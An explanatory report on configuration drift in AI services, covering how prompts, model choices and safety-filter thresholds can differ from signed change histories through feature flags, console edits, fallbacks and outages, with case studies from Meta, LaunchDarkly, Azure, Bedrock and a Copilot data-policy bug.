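# Drift between recorded configuration history and what AI services run in production

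## From a signed repository to a running AI service

An AI service is a program that passes users' requests to a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, and returns the model's output. Its behaviour depends on the model's trained weights and on settings, which the operator can change in minutes without retraining the model. An operator can keep these settings in a signed repository, a version-controlled store in which each change carries its author's cryptographic signature. Configuration drift is a difference between the settings that apply to a request and the settings recorded as being in force.

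Drift matters most to people who can see only the record. If a regulator or an incident investigator asks which threshold a content filter used on a given day, they will probably receive the change history. That history can be genuine even if the servers were using a different threshold.

### The settings

The system prompt is standing text that the operator places before the user's message, such as an instruction to discuss only the company's products. The model version determines which trained model answers. Sampling settings control how the program picks each next word from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely, and a "top-k" limit allows only the k most probable candidates. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that checks the system's inputs, outputs or tool calls (the model's requests to run another program). An operator may have several guardrails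 to choose from. Many return a score, and the safety threshold is the score at which the service blocks the text, flags it or sends it elsewhere. Routing rules assign requests to models and servers, such as sending short questions to a cheaper model.

Any of these can change without a new release of the program. Firebase (2026), Google's platform for app developers, advertises that a developer can rewrite the system instructions, swap the model or adjust the safety settings in a web console, with the change going live instantly. A companion guide from Firebase explains how to set conditions so that users get different instructions and models depending on their device, location or audience group. Remote changes are also useful for safety, since a developer who discovers a bad prompt can replace it without waiting for users to update their apps.

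It also means that a value can reach users without passing through the repository. Amazon Web Services' guidance *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* lists manual console edits among the common problems, because they make development, test and production environments diverge. At the lowest of its five maturity levels, teams notice such differences only after incidents. The guidance is mostly about differences between environments, but it also recommends that operators automatically detect drift from approved baselines, which is the kind of drift this report covers.

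### One threshold on its way to a request

Suppose a classifier scores each response from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to be harmful, and an engineer wants the service to block responses that score 0.80 or higher. She edits one line in a settings file and commits the change with Git, a version-control system.

Git protects that commit well. *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) explains that every commit contains a hash covering all the files in the repository and the hashes of the commits before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if its input changes, so anyone who later rewrote 0.80 as 0.85 in an old commit would alter the identifier of that commit and of every commit built on it. A signature ties the commit to the holder of a key, and hosting services such as GitHub check it against a public key on the author's account (GitHub,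 *About commit signature verification*). Signing is optional, though, and fairly rare. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found verified signatures on only 10% of commits across five years of work in 60 open-source repositories. The rate may be higher in companies' internal repositories, but that isn't a safe assumption.

The first gap appears when the commit joins the main branch. A branch is a pointer to a commit, and Git does not sign pointers. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that a hostile server can therefore present an older commit as the newest one, and the signature will still verify because the older commit is real. The hosting service stores the rules about who must review a change in its own database, outside Git. An administrator can switch off required reviews, push a commit and switch them back on, leaving a trace only in the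 service's own log.

Tags, the named pointers that mark releases, have the same weakness. In March 2025, an attacker with a leaked access token redirected almost every tag of tj-actions/changed-files, a build component that about 23,000 repositories used, to a malicious version. Projects that fetched the component by tag during the attack got that version. A deployment system that fetches its settings by branch or tag name relies on the same kind of pointer.

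Next the build system packages the settings and the deployment system distributes them. Emergency changes tend to enter at this stage. During an outage, an engineer may set a value directly on the servers and mean to record it afterwards. This value, called an override, takes precedence over the one recorded in the repository. Deployment can also miss a machine, which then keeps running the previous revision. OpenTelemetry's *Open Agent Management Protocol*, a standard for managing fleets of monitoring programs, provides for such failures. Each program reports the hash of the last configuration it received and, separately, whether it has applied that configuration, is still applying it or has failed to. The separate status is needed because a program can have the right file, and so report the right hash, while still running the old settings.

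When the request arrives, the program may get the threshold from a flag service instead of reading it from a file. A feature flag is a rule that selects a setting or a code path at run time for a particular user, group or share of traffic. Someone with access to the flag service's console can edit the rule, and the edit creates no commit unless the operator has connected the console to the repository.

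The flag service may also fail to respond. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard for how programs call such services, requires the call to return a default supplied by the programmer whenever something goes wrong, and forbids it to crash. The same default applies if the program has no flag service configured, and it should apply if the service returns a value of the wrong type. This is sound, since an outage at the flag service shouldn't take down the product, but it makes a failure to read the configuration look like normal operation. The standard also advises against logging inside these calls, because they run so often that errors would flood the logs. Programmers can attach their own logging hook, and whether using the default leaves any trace may depend on whether one of them did.

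Firebase's guide contains a small version of the same problem. Developers download the current default values from the console and ship them inside the app, in case the app cannot fetch newer ones. The console values can change later, but the file in an installed app does not change with them. The sample code also sets a minimum of one hour between fetches, though developers can add a separate listener that brings changes in sooner.

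### Effective configuration

Splunk's *Effective configuration of OTel Collectors*, documentation for one of those monitoring programs, defines effective configuration as the complete and active configuration that the program uses, even when it comes from several files. An AI service needs a narrower unit, because two users can get different settings from the same server in the same second. Effective configuration here means the settings that apply to one request on one server, after the program has resolved all overrides and defaults. As a function:

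$$E = f(R, O, F, c, D)$$

$R$ is the repository revision that this server has loaded, $O$ is the overrides on that server, $F$ is the flag rules it can currently read, $c$ is the context of the request, and $D$ is the defaults in the program. The order of precedence is part of $f$, so a new version of the program can change $E$ even when every input stays the same. $R$, $O$ and $F$ can differ between servers at the same moment. OpenFeature lets a program build $c$ by merging global data, the arguments of the call and data attached to the running thread.

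For example, the repository might hold a threshold of 0.80, which deployment publishes to the flag service as the ordinary value. A flag rule sets 0.95 for some accounts, such as those of security researchers whose legitimate work keeps triggering the classifier. The program still contains a fallback value of 0.90, which an engineer wrote before the team tightened the threshold to 0.80. One server has lost its connection to the flag service.

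| Account | Server | Threshold in force | Response scoring 0.85 | Response scoring 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Connected | 0.80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| In the flag group | Connected | 0.95 | Passes | Passes |
| Either kind | Cut off | 0.90 | Passes | Blocked |

Three values are in use, but the repository records only one. The 0.95 was set deliberately, so drift isn't always a mistake. The 0.90 is stranger because it loosens the filter for ordinary accounts but tightens it for the security researchers. The researchers may well complain that the service blocks them on some attempts but not others. Ordinary users are less likely to report receiving a response that scored 0.85.

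The repository's hash is identical in all three rows but the threshold is different in each, so the threshold can't be calculated from the hash alone. Storing the flag rules and the program's source code in the repository too would help only partly. The hash would then identify the rule "0.95 for this group" and the fallback of 0.90, but not which servers were cut off at noon or, if the membership list is in a customer database, who belonged to the group. An auditor would know every value that *could* have applied but not which one did. The hash also doesn't show that any server loaded that revision. That takes evidence from the server itself, such as remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what a machine has loaded.

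Better records of individual flag evaluations would close part of the gap. OpenTelemetry's *Feature flag* conventions include a field for the reason behind each value, with standard entries for a cached value, a pre-configured default, an error, a pseudorandom assignment and a value that may be out of date. An event with both the number and the reason would distinguish the 0.90 from the other two. OpenFeature describes such details as "best effort", since not every flag service can supply them. The program also generates these details itself, so a bug could make it report 0.80 while comparing scores against 0.90.

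### Other things that go by the name of drift

Machine-learning engineers more often use "drift" to mean a decline in a model's accuracy as its input data become less like its training data. For example, a harmful-message classifier trained on last year's slang may give a score of 0.70 to a message that should score 0.90. Harmful messages then fall below the 0.80 threshold and get through, but there is no configuration drift because the threshold has not changed.

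A changed threshold and a change in incoming data can look alike on a dashboard, because in both cases the service blocks less. Replaying a stored set of old inputs helps to tell them apart. If the old inputs get the same scores as before but different decisions, the threshold has changed. If their scores and decisions both match and the misses are all on new material, the incoming data have changed. If the scores themselves have shifted, the classifier or the software it runs on has probably changed.

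A supplier can change what an AI service runs without the operator knowing. Many operators rent a model from another company through a "version-pinned" address, which is supposed to serve the same model indefinitely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify this. The provider may replace its inference software, reduce the model's numerical precision to save money or switch to a lighter model at busy times. The model name in the operator's effective configuration still matches the record, but what the provider serves under that name is slightly different. Even without such changes, identical requests return fluctuating probabilities, partly because other requests in the same batch affect the computation, so a changed answer is weak evidence that anyone changed a setting.

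### What a log can establish

A log of configuration changes can have four properties that are easy to confuse. Authenticity means that each entry comes from the person it names. Tamper evidence means that readers can detect whether an existing entry has been altered or deleted. Log completeness means that every configuration that ran has an entry. Currency means that the reader sees the latest state of the log, not a genuine but older one.

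Signatures provide the first. Hash chains provide the second. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so readers who have kept a trustworthy copy of a recent hash can detect a change to any earlier entry. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, ask a log's keeper to prove that any given logged event is still there and that today's log extends the version readers saw earlier without contradicting it. Both proofs concern only events that somebody logged. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), a draft on supply-chain records from the internet's main standards body, likewise lists authentic statements and append-only registration as separate guarantees. It adds a proof that a given statement is in the log, but all of these guarantees can hold even if an issuer never makes a statement.

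The three thresholds show that the checks reveal little about completeness. Two companies could have identical signed histories that end at 0.80, yet one runs every request at 0.80 while somebody at the other has used a console to set 0.95 for a group of accounts. An auditor who verifies every signature and recomputes every hash would get the same clean result at both, so the result can't help her distinguish them.

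A log's mathematics cannot guarantee that the log is complete, so that guarantee has to come from elsewhere. One approach is to have systems reject anything unlogged. A transparency log is an append-only public or third-party record of hashes, and the best-known ones cover the certificates that identify websites. Google's Chrome browser checks that certain certificates appear in a known log before it accepts them, which gives website owners a strong reason to log theirs. A server could in principle refuse any threshold that lacks a log entry. The fallback value is harder to handle because the server uses it when no other source can supply a number. Operators would have to log the fallback in advance as a permitted setting, or accept that the service stops when the flag service does.

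Another way to check a log is to compare it with what it describes. Yelgundhalli and colleagues built gittuf, a system in which every push to a Git repository adds a signed entry to a shared log. A developer who downloads the repository can compare the newest commit on a branch with the log's last entry for that branch, and a mismatch reveals a change to the branch that nobody properly logged. This works because she has a copy of the branch. She has no such access to a production server's memory, so testing whether the log of a live threshold is complete must start with independent observations of the running service.

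A stale copy of a signed repository is hard to detect because its signatures are still valid. King (2016), writing on the Git developers' mailing list, described a repository with signed states A, B and C, where B has a bug and C has the fix. An attacker can give B to someone who holds A, and the signatures do not reveal that C exists. Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues (2016), in *On omitting commits and committing omissions*, studied a wider class of such attacks, which show developers inconsistent views of one repository and leave no trace afterwards. The gittuf paper excludes the serving of stale data from its scope, on the grounds that developers talk to one another enough to notice. That is reasonable for a team of programmers, but servers do not compare versions unless an engineer builds a way for them to do so. Even without an attacker, a server that missed the last deployment will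 keep applying last month's threshold, which still has a valid signature.

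## Dynamic configuration and feature flags: Meta's Configerator and Gatekeeper

For more than a decade, Meta, formerly Facebook, has published details of how it carries settings from a repository to live servers. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, a 2015 conference paper by Tang and colleagues, describes the system, and acolyer (2015) summarises the paper under the same title. The core tool, Configerator, stores settings in Git and pushes each new version to the servers without a software release. A second tool, Gatekeeper, uses those settings to decide which users get which features.

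### From an edit to the whole fleet

An engineer writes a setting as a short program, and a compiler turns it into a data file that servers can read. During compilation, developer-written validators check the setting for obvious errors, such as a percentage above 100. Another engineer then reviews the change like any code change. If the change affects the website, the system also tests it in a sandbox.

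The system then runs a canary test, applying the new value to a small share of production machines and comparing them with the rest. A test plan might start with 20 servers and move on to a cluster of thousands. The system could reject a change if, for example, users on the new value click much less than users on the old one. After the test, the change enters the shared Git repository. A watcher program detects the commit and sends it to a distribution service, which relays it through a tree of machines to every server that needs it.

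muratbuffalo (2016), in *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook*, quotes the paper's timings. The canary test took about ten minutes. Committing the change took 5 seconds, the watcher needed another 5 to fetch it, and distribution to hundreds of thousands of servers took about 4.5. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), a podcast episode, an engineer says that changes now regularly reach the whole fleet within five seconds.

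The volume of changes has grown even more. In 2015, Facebook's engineers and programs made thousands of configuration changes a day. By 2024 the figure was over 100,000, according to @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius*, a post from Meta's engineering conference. Programs made many of the changes even in 2015. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a secondary summary of the paper, puts the automated share of commits at 39%. Its companion summary, *Facebook Configuration Management*, puts the share at 89% for "raw" settings, which skip the compiler. The signature on an automated commit identifies a program, so an investigator has to look further to find the person who chose the value.

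The first of those summaries also attributes 16% of high-impact incidents over three months to configuration management. In one case, a canary test caught a problem with a change, but engineers could overrule failed tests at the time, and one released the change anyway, causing crashes.

### Settings that run before anyone commits them

Because the canary test comes before the commit, a new value runs on live servers while the main branch still contains the old one. If the test fails, the value may never enter the main branch, even though live servers have used it for real users for several minutes.

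One of Meta's later tests, regional config validation, picks one of more than 20 data centre regions at random and applies the new value there for about ten minutes. It compares that region's errors, crashes, revenue and user engagement with normal levels, and blocks the change if they look wrong. @Scale describes an engineer who set a timeout too low and broke logins across a region. The test stopped the change from spreading to other regions. Someone who had only the history of values released worldwide could not explain the login failures.

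Meta keeps a separate log of these tests, so the full history of what ran is in the repository and the test log together. Engineers search the log with a tool called Venn. An engineer enters each region where trouble appeared and the time it appeared there. Venn finds the changes that the system was testing or releasing in each region at that time, then keeps only those common to all of them. Using one rollout step typically narrows hundreds of changes to 10 to 20, and using two narrows them to one to five. The method depends on changes having gone through the tests. Two outages reported in the press in 2024 came from changes that hadn't been tested enough, and engineers found them harder to diagnose.

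Engineers have also tested changes by hand. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes overriding a setting on one of a service's 12 machines, watching that machine, and removing the override if it performs badly. An engineer who forgot to remove the override would leave that machine running a value that nobody had committed.

### What Meta's health checks can catch

Regional validation covered about 5% of configuration changes at the start of Meta's 2024 safety campaign and over 15% a few months later. According to @Scale, coverage would probably never reach 100%, because changes to security settings and traffic routing often can't wait ten minutes. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change now passes through the company's Service Health Checker as a mandatory gate. Meta may have reached full coverage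 in two years, or the gate may apply only quick checks to urgent changes. The paper does not give a breakdown by type of change.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because engineers stop believing a check that often fails for no reason. KL and colleagues report that a year of work reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers checked that figure by classifying 500 random failures and found it was about half a percentage point too low. In the podcast, Meta's engineers describe someone whose change crashed servers in a test. The person assumed the failure was noise and tried again. Another system detected the repeated spikes and warned that the change was about to break the site.

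Adding more checks makes false alarms more likely. If check $i$ passes a harmless change with probability $p_i$, and the checks fail independently, the chance that the change passes all of them is

$$P = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a harmless change has an 86% chance of passing three checks but a 23% chance of passing six. Dropping the least reliable of the six raises that chance to 76%. Meta therefore measures each check's reliability by running it on a setting that no service uses, and skips the check while it is unreliable. Two edits made to the same setting a week apart may go through different checks, so a record that a change "passed" should list the checks the system skipped.

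Some of Meta's services read certain settings only when they start, so they keep using the old value until they restart, however quickly the new one is delivered. An engineer on the podcast calls these settings the riskiest and the hardest to test, since a bad value may cause no trouble until long after its release. For some services, Meta now forces a restart during the test.

For an AI service, the larger weakness is what the checks measure. If an operator loosened a content filter by mistake, the change would probably pass checks on crashes, errors, revenue and engagement, because blocking less rarely breaks anything and might even increase engagement. Catching the mistake requires checking the filter's decisions, for example by measuring the share of known harmful test messages it blocks.

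### How a percentage rollout chooses users

Gatekeeper stores its rules as configuration, so engineers can change them live. It first checks users against a feature's conditions, which Facebook called restraints, such as country, device, employment at Facebook or number of friends. It then admits a chosen share of the users who meet them. acolyer quotes a typical launch, which starts with the feature's own developers and expands to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees. The launch might then reach 5% of users in one region before a similar expansion worldwide. In 2014 Facebook's engineers created or updated tens of thousands of these rule sets.

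The choice of users has to be repeatable, or a person might see a feature on one page and lose it on the next. Flag systems commonly use a hash for this, which saves storing a list of users. The program joins the flag's name to the user's identifier, hashes the result and reduces it to a bucket number:

$$b = H(\text{flag name} \,\|\, \text{user ID}) \bmod 10{,}000$$

The user is in the rollout if $b < 100p$, where $p$ is the rollout share in per cent.

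For example, suppose an operator introduces a new system prompt through a flag called "new-prompt", and the hash for user 4182 is 2,914,080,734. Dividing by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 734, so she is in bucket 734. At a 5% rollout, buckets 0 to 499 get the new prompt and she keeps the old one. When the operator raises the share to 10%, buckets 0 to 999 get the new prompt, so she gets it too. She keeps it at 50%, since raising the share only adds users. If the operator then goes back to 5% because of complaints, user 4182 gets the old prompt again. The history lists the four percentages but doesn't mention her.

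Including the flag's name gives her an effectively unrelated bucket for every other flag. Without the name, people in the lowest buckets would be the first to receive every experiment. Because the name is included, renaming a flag halfway through a rollout reshuffles everyone.

### Reconstructing what one user received

The calculation always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so an investigator could in principle repeat it months later, but the inputs are hard to recover. Suppose a commit raising the share from 5% to 10% entered the repository at 14:03:00, and user 4182 sent a message at 14:03:06. At the speeds Facebook reported in 2015, some servers might have had the new rule by then and others might not. The investigator can't tell which prompt the user received unless the server logged which version of the rule it used.

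| What to log with the request | Why the change history cannot supply it |
|---|---|
| Version of the flag rules on that server | Servers receive a change at different moments |
| Identifier that the program hashed | An account, a device and a session would give different buckets |
| User attributes that the conditions tested | A user's country or number of friends may have changed since |
| Version of the program | It contains the hash function, the code for each condition and the fallback value |
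| Value used, and the reason for it | A cached or fallback value may not match the current rules |

The last row is enough to show what the user received, if the program reported it correctly. An investigator can use the other rows to check whether the user *should* have received it.

Gatekeeper ran billions of checks per second, so Facebook could hardly have stored all of this for each one. A chatbot may need only a few flag checks per response, and generating the response takes far more computing than the checks. Logging the checks should therefore be practical, although the user attributes are personal data and the operator would need a reason to keep them.

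### Prompts on a commercial flag platform

An operator without Meta's resources can rent a commercial flag platform such as LaunchDarkly, whose AI Configs product manages prompts and model choices. In LaunchDarkly's guide to connecting an existing AI agent, the agent fetches its model settings and instructions from the platform while it runs. The servers therefore get their settings from the vendor's database rather than from the repository, as they do at Meta, and the operator's repository at best holds a copy.

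LaunchDarkly advertises "a full audit trail of changes" for AI Configs and, in *Introducing AI Experiments and AI Versioning*, promises audit logs across all resources. These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Even a log with an entry for every edit cannot by itself establish what one user received, for the reasons in the table. An auditor would also need each entry to contain the full text before and after the edit, the time and the account responsible. Nobody could reconstruct the old prompt from an entry that said only "prompt updated".

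LaunchDarkly explains in a product announcement that customers can require approval before an edit to a prompt or a targeting rule goes live, so review depends on each customer's settings. If an administrator can switch the requirement off, it has the same weakness as the review rules on a Git hosting service. An auditor should ask for the history of the approval setting and a list of any accounts allowed to skip approval, because a log of approved changes is weak evidence if some edits never needed approval.

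Operators can connect the platform to a repository through its API. The reference pages for LaunchDarkly's *AI Configs* list calls that read the current configurations and their targeting rules, and calls that update them. A script could use the update calls to publish every commit to the platform, but the two would stay in sync only while nobody edited the platform directly. Someone who changed a prompt there would create drift until the script next overwrote it, and the repository would have no record of the edit. A script could instead export the live values every hour and commit any changes. This would catch most direct edits, but miss one made at 10:10 and reversed at 10:40.

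The interface also has calls to update prompt snippets and list where they are used. Editing a shared snippet can change every prompt that includes it without changing the text of their templates. The export should therefore contain the prompt with its snippets filled in.

### Fallback values during an outage

A fallback value in an AI service can include a prompt and a choice of model. An example in LaunchDarkly's Python documentation sets GPT-4 as the default model, with a one-sentence instruction to act as a research assistant. A developer might write a similarly brief default, then spend a year refining the live prompt on the platform, adding rules about medical advice or self-harm. If the program can't get the live version, it uses the original sentence and perhaps an older model.

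This happened to LaunchDarkly's customers during a long outage in October 2025. It began late on 19 October, Pacific time, when DNS failures at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cut off access to one of its main databases. In the first of two phases described in LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving*, which lasted until 11:40 the next morning, affected customers could not log in to change their flags, and many programs on users' devices in the US stopped receiving updates. Programs on customers' servers still worked normally, but an operator who discovered a harmful prompt that morning might have been unable to withdraw it through the platform.

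The second phase began at 11:48, when LaunchDarkly made an internal change to reduce the load on its web application. The change sent traffic through an older route with empty caches. Customers' programs retried their failed connections so often that they overwhelmed the streaming service and its load balancers. The connection error rate for server programs reached about 99% worldwide. Service recovered quickly in Europe but was not fully back in the US until shortly after midnight.

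The share of services using fallback values could differ from the 99% error rate. Pingoru's *LaunchDarkly incident* (2025), a third-party copy of LaunchDarkly's status updates, includes the company's advice from about two hours before the second phase that programs with a local cache should keep the last flag values they had received, and that others should use the values written in their code. A server that had been running since the previous day would normally still have its old values. One that started during the outage, perhaps because traffic had increased, would have none unless the operator had arranged a cache for it. Two servers behind one web address could therefore use different prompts for hours. LaunchDarkly's account gives no estimate of how many programs fell back to their built-in values.

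Later outages followed a similar pattern. LaunchDarkly's July notice, *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* (2026), gives customers almost identical advice about cached and in-code values. LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) reports that an internal configuration change in August caused 12 minutes of elevated errors for server programs opening new streaming connections. Some requests to the web application also failed over about half an hour. Programs with an existing streaming connection were unaffected, so a customer who checked only long-running servers would have found nothing wrong.

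Facebook's 2015 design handled failures differently. Each server kept a copy of its settings on disk, which applications could read even if every part of Configerator failed, including the Git repository. The copy might be out of date, but a committed value in it would still have an entry in the configuration history. In the terms used for logs, an old cached value is a failure of currency. A fallback value that appears only in the program's source code is a failure of completeness, because the configuration history has no entry for it. The cached value is usually easier to investigate afterwards, but it isn't always safer. If the last value a server received was the harmful prompt that the operator was trying to withdraw, a cautious fallback would have been safer.

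LaunchDarkly also lost event data from its US and EU environments during the October outage, until 3:00 in the afternoon, about three hours into the second phase. But the company also describes its EU environment as unaffected, so the extent of the loss there is unclear. Flag platforms use these events to collect reports of which flag values customers' programs have served. An operator who relied on the vendor for those reports could have lost them for the hours when its servers were most likely to be serving different values.

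If user 4182 had sent her message that afternoon, with the rollout at 10%, the hash would still have put her in bucket 734. An investigator who repeated the calculation would conclude that she received the new prompt. But a server that had started at 1:00 without a cache would have had no rollout rule to apply, so it would have given her the prompt the developer had written into the program.

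## Admin consoles: AI filters and data policies at Microsoft and Amazon

A company that rents a language model from Microsoft or Amazon can rent safety filters with it. The provider keeps the filter settings in its own systems, and the company's staff can edit them on a web page called the admin console. As with feature flags on a commercial platform, the company's repository may hold a copy of these settings or no record of them.

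### Content filters on Azure

Microsoft runs a content filter alongside the models on Azure, its cloud service. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, the filter's classifiers check for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and rate the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. The customer chooses the lowest severity that the filter blocks, which is medium by default.

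| Threshold | Low-severity text | Medium-severity text | High-severity text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium (default) | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| High | Passes | Passes | Blocked |

The threshold names are easy to misread because "high" blocks the least. When someone raises the violence threshold to high, the filter becomes weaker, but a reviewer skimming the log could think it became stricter.

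Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that customers set the thresholds separately for prompts and for the model's responses. Four categories in two directions make eight thresholds, each with three possible values, so there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations before counting the optional classifiers for jailbreak attempts and copied text or code. An investigator could not tell which combination was set from an entry that recorded only "content filter updated".

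A custom filter has no effect until someone attaches it to a deployment, the named copy of a model that an application calls. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant keeps blocking customers who describe assaults and car crashes. In the console, an administrator creates a filter with the violence threshold for prompts set to high and selects the assistant's deployment. If that deployment already has a filter, the console asks her to confirm the replacement, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*, a guide to an earlier version of the console. This step guards against accidental replacement but doesn't require a second person's review. The application keeps calling the same deployment name, so nothing changes in its code or the repository.

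She could also have edited the existing filter's thresholds. Microsoft allows several deployments to share one filter, so that edit could have loosened filtering in other applications too. An investigator needs a history of both which filter each deployment used and what each filter contained to establish which threshold applied on a given day.

Microsoft lets all customers change the thresholds, but requires its approval before they switch the filters partly or fully off. An insurer, for example, would need approval to remove its violence filter, but not to move the threshold from low to high, which lets through two of the three harmful grades. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. These rules apply to whole organisations. Each customer decides which of its employees can edit a filter by setting their access permissions in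 Azure.

According to a stricter answer on Microsoft's support forum, the default filter still applies to most customers, who must apply for more relaxed filtering. The product documentation is the better authority, but the insurer could settle the question by sending its assistant a few medium-severity prompts. If the filter blocked them, the console's "high" setting would have no effect.

### Drafts and versions on Amazon Bedrock

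Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, separates the copy of a guardrail that people edit from the copies meant for production. AWS's *Guardrail API Example* explains that staff write the guardrail as a working draft, which they can edit indefinitely. When they are satisfied, they save a snapshot of the draft as a numbered version, which later edits to the draft don't change.

An application must specify which copy of a guardrail to use. AWS's *GuardrailConfiguration*, a reference page for programmers, lists the version field as required and accepting either a number or the word DRAFT. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* tells customers to use a numbered version in production. But a developer will reasonably write DRAFT while building an application, and may forget to replace it before launch. The application's behaviour should then change with every edit to the guardrail, because the draft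 always reflects the latest edit.

AWS's sample code includes a guardrail to prevent fiduciary advice. A bank might have a similar one, with a rule against recommending investments, saved as version 1. If an employee investigating a complaint removes the rule from the draft at 14:00, tries a few questions in the console's test window and restores the rule at 14:20, an application that uses version 1 is unaffected, but one that uses DRAFT may recommend investments to customers for those 20 minutes. Afterwards the draft is identical to version 1 again, and the list of versions doesn't show the edit, because Bedrock makes a snapshot only when someone requests one.

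Numbered versions work well with a repository. If the bank stores the version number in its settings file, moving from version 1 to version 2 requires a commit, with a signature and perhaps a review. But the commit records only the new number, while the rules themselves are stored at AWS. AWS also makes the description of a new version optional, so the bank should export the full text of each version and commit it too.

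Auditors who request a guardrail's details without specifying a version get the draft, according to AWS's *View information about guardrail versions*. If production uses version 1, a nightly script that compares this draft with the repository is checking the wrong copy. It may report an edit that never reached a customer, or find that the repository matches the draft while production runs an older version.

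### What the audit logs keep

As with prompts on a flag platform, an investigator needs the old and new values as well as the name of whoever made the edit. AWS says CloudTrail, its audit log, captures "change attribution" (who made a change), and recommends using it with CloudFormation drift detection, which compares live resources with a template. For the bank's draft, attribution alone would show the investigator only that one employee made two edits 20 minutes apart.

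CloudTrail logs requests to AWS's services. A request to update a guardrail must include the new settings but need not include the old ones. Even if a log entry preserves the whole request, an investigator has to look for the old values in an earlier entry. If that entry has expired, or if the log omits some fields for confidentiality, she can't compare the old and new settings. Azure's activity log also records operations on resources, with the time and the account responsible. It is good evidence that somebody updated a filter, but it may not contain all eight thresholds, old or new.

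A customer can test whether the log would support an investigation. On a test resource, an engineer changes the violence threshold for prompts from medium to high, then attaches a different filter to the deployment. She gives the raw log entries to a colleague who doesn't know what she did, and he tries to work out the old and new threshold and the old and new filter. If he can tell only that she made two changes, the company has to save the values itself.

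On Bedrock, staff can do that by creating a version before and after each edit to the draft. On Azure, a script could monitor the activity log and export the filters and their attachments whenever a change appears. Like an hourly export of prompts, it could miss a value that someone quickly replaced.

### A correct policy with no effect

In early 2026, some Microsoft customers had correct policies and accurate records, but Microsoft's software did not apply the policies in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents. Companies can attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to these emails and documents. They can then keep labelled items away from Copilot with a data-loss-prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about where sensitive information may go.

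Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how such a rule should work. The author sent a message with the Confidential label about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

For several weeks, Copilot did disclose such content from two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Windows Central quotes Microsoft's notice to customers, which acknowledges that Copilot was summarising labelled emails covered by a DLP policy. Other folders were apparently unaffected. However, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages presumably include the threads below them, which contain text that other people wrote.

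Customers first reported the behaviour on 21 January. Microsoft issued service notice CW1226324 on 3 February. The Stack, which saw Microsoft's log of alerts from that day, reports that the company identified a "code issue" and began deploying a patch within three hours. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* dates the start of a staggered fix to 10 February, possibly because Microsoft posted an update that day about the fix spreading through its servers.

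About a week after opening the notice, Microsoft marked the issue as ongoing since 21 January. According to The Stack, it is unclear whether that was the day an update broke the policy or the day of the first complaint, in which case the fault is older. TechInformed reports that the public copies of the notice omit when the defect entered the software, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed. Microsoft said the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February. The company also told the press that it had deployed a "configuration update" to enterprise customers worldwide.

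Microsoft described the cause as a code issue and the repair as a configuration update. Both can be true, since engineers can often switch off faulty code by changing a setting. In that case, Microsoft's own configuration history would record the repair. A customer's policy history would show neither the fault nor the repair, because the customer's policy did not change.

Microsoft stressed to the press that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact" and that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. The second point matters because users could always open their own drafts. But the policy was meant to keep labelled text out of Copilot, whoever was asking. Copilot did not follow the policy in those two folders, so it gave the customer no protection there. Microsoft did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries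 within organisations.

### Finding a setting that isn't enforced

Comparing settings would not have found the Copilot fault. An administrator opening the console would have seen the right rule, and a nightly script checking it against a signed repository would have reported a match. Customers discovered the problem from Copilot's answers. Even specialists could miss it. The Office365ITPros author learned of the problem from a reader's comment, although the notice listed his own organisation as affected. The fix had arrived by the time he ran the Project Bunny test.

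Running his test regularly would probably have caught the fault, because a message he had sent himself would be in Sent Items. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, recommends recording Copilot's answer to a prompt before the policy exists and repeating the prompt once it is in force. The earlier answer shows that Copilot can find the material. Without it, a failed search could be mistaken for a successful block.

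A company needs to keep testing after launch because the provider can change its software at any time. It could place labelled emails in several folders, each with a different invented word, and ask Copilot about every word once a day. Using several folders matters because a test of the inbox alone would have passed throughout January and February. Each folder would also need an unlabelled email to confirm that the search still worked there.

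A test can fail even when the software works. Bertram warns that a file can have the label "Highly Confidential" while no DLP rule for Copilot refers to that label. In that case the configuration is incomplete, and the customer can fix it by adding a rule. He also finds that citations and files uploaded with a prompt can still leak information after the policy is in place. A company that treated every leak as a software fault would raise alarms about gaps in what the policy covers.

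An administrator can distinguish a missing log entry from an unenforced setting by comparing the provider's live setting with the record, then testing what the service does.

| Case | Does the live setting match the record? | Does the service apply the live setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's filter, loosened in the console | No | Yes |
| Copilot's DLP policy, early 2026 | Yes | Not in Sent Items or Drafts |

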